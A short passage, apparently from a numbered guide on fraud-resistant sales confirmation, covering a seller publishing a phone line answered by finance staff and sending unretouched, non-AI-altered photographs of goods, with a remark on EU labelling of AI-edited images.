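6. It publishes a telephone number for confirmations on its website and asks buyers to look it up there. Someone in finance, who can see the record but didn't negotiate the sale, answers the calls.

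X should also send an original photograph of the brackets, taken with an ordinary or signing camera and not retouched with AI. If X uses AI to add missing crates, EU law requires a visible label, and the buyer will rightly ask about the missing crates.
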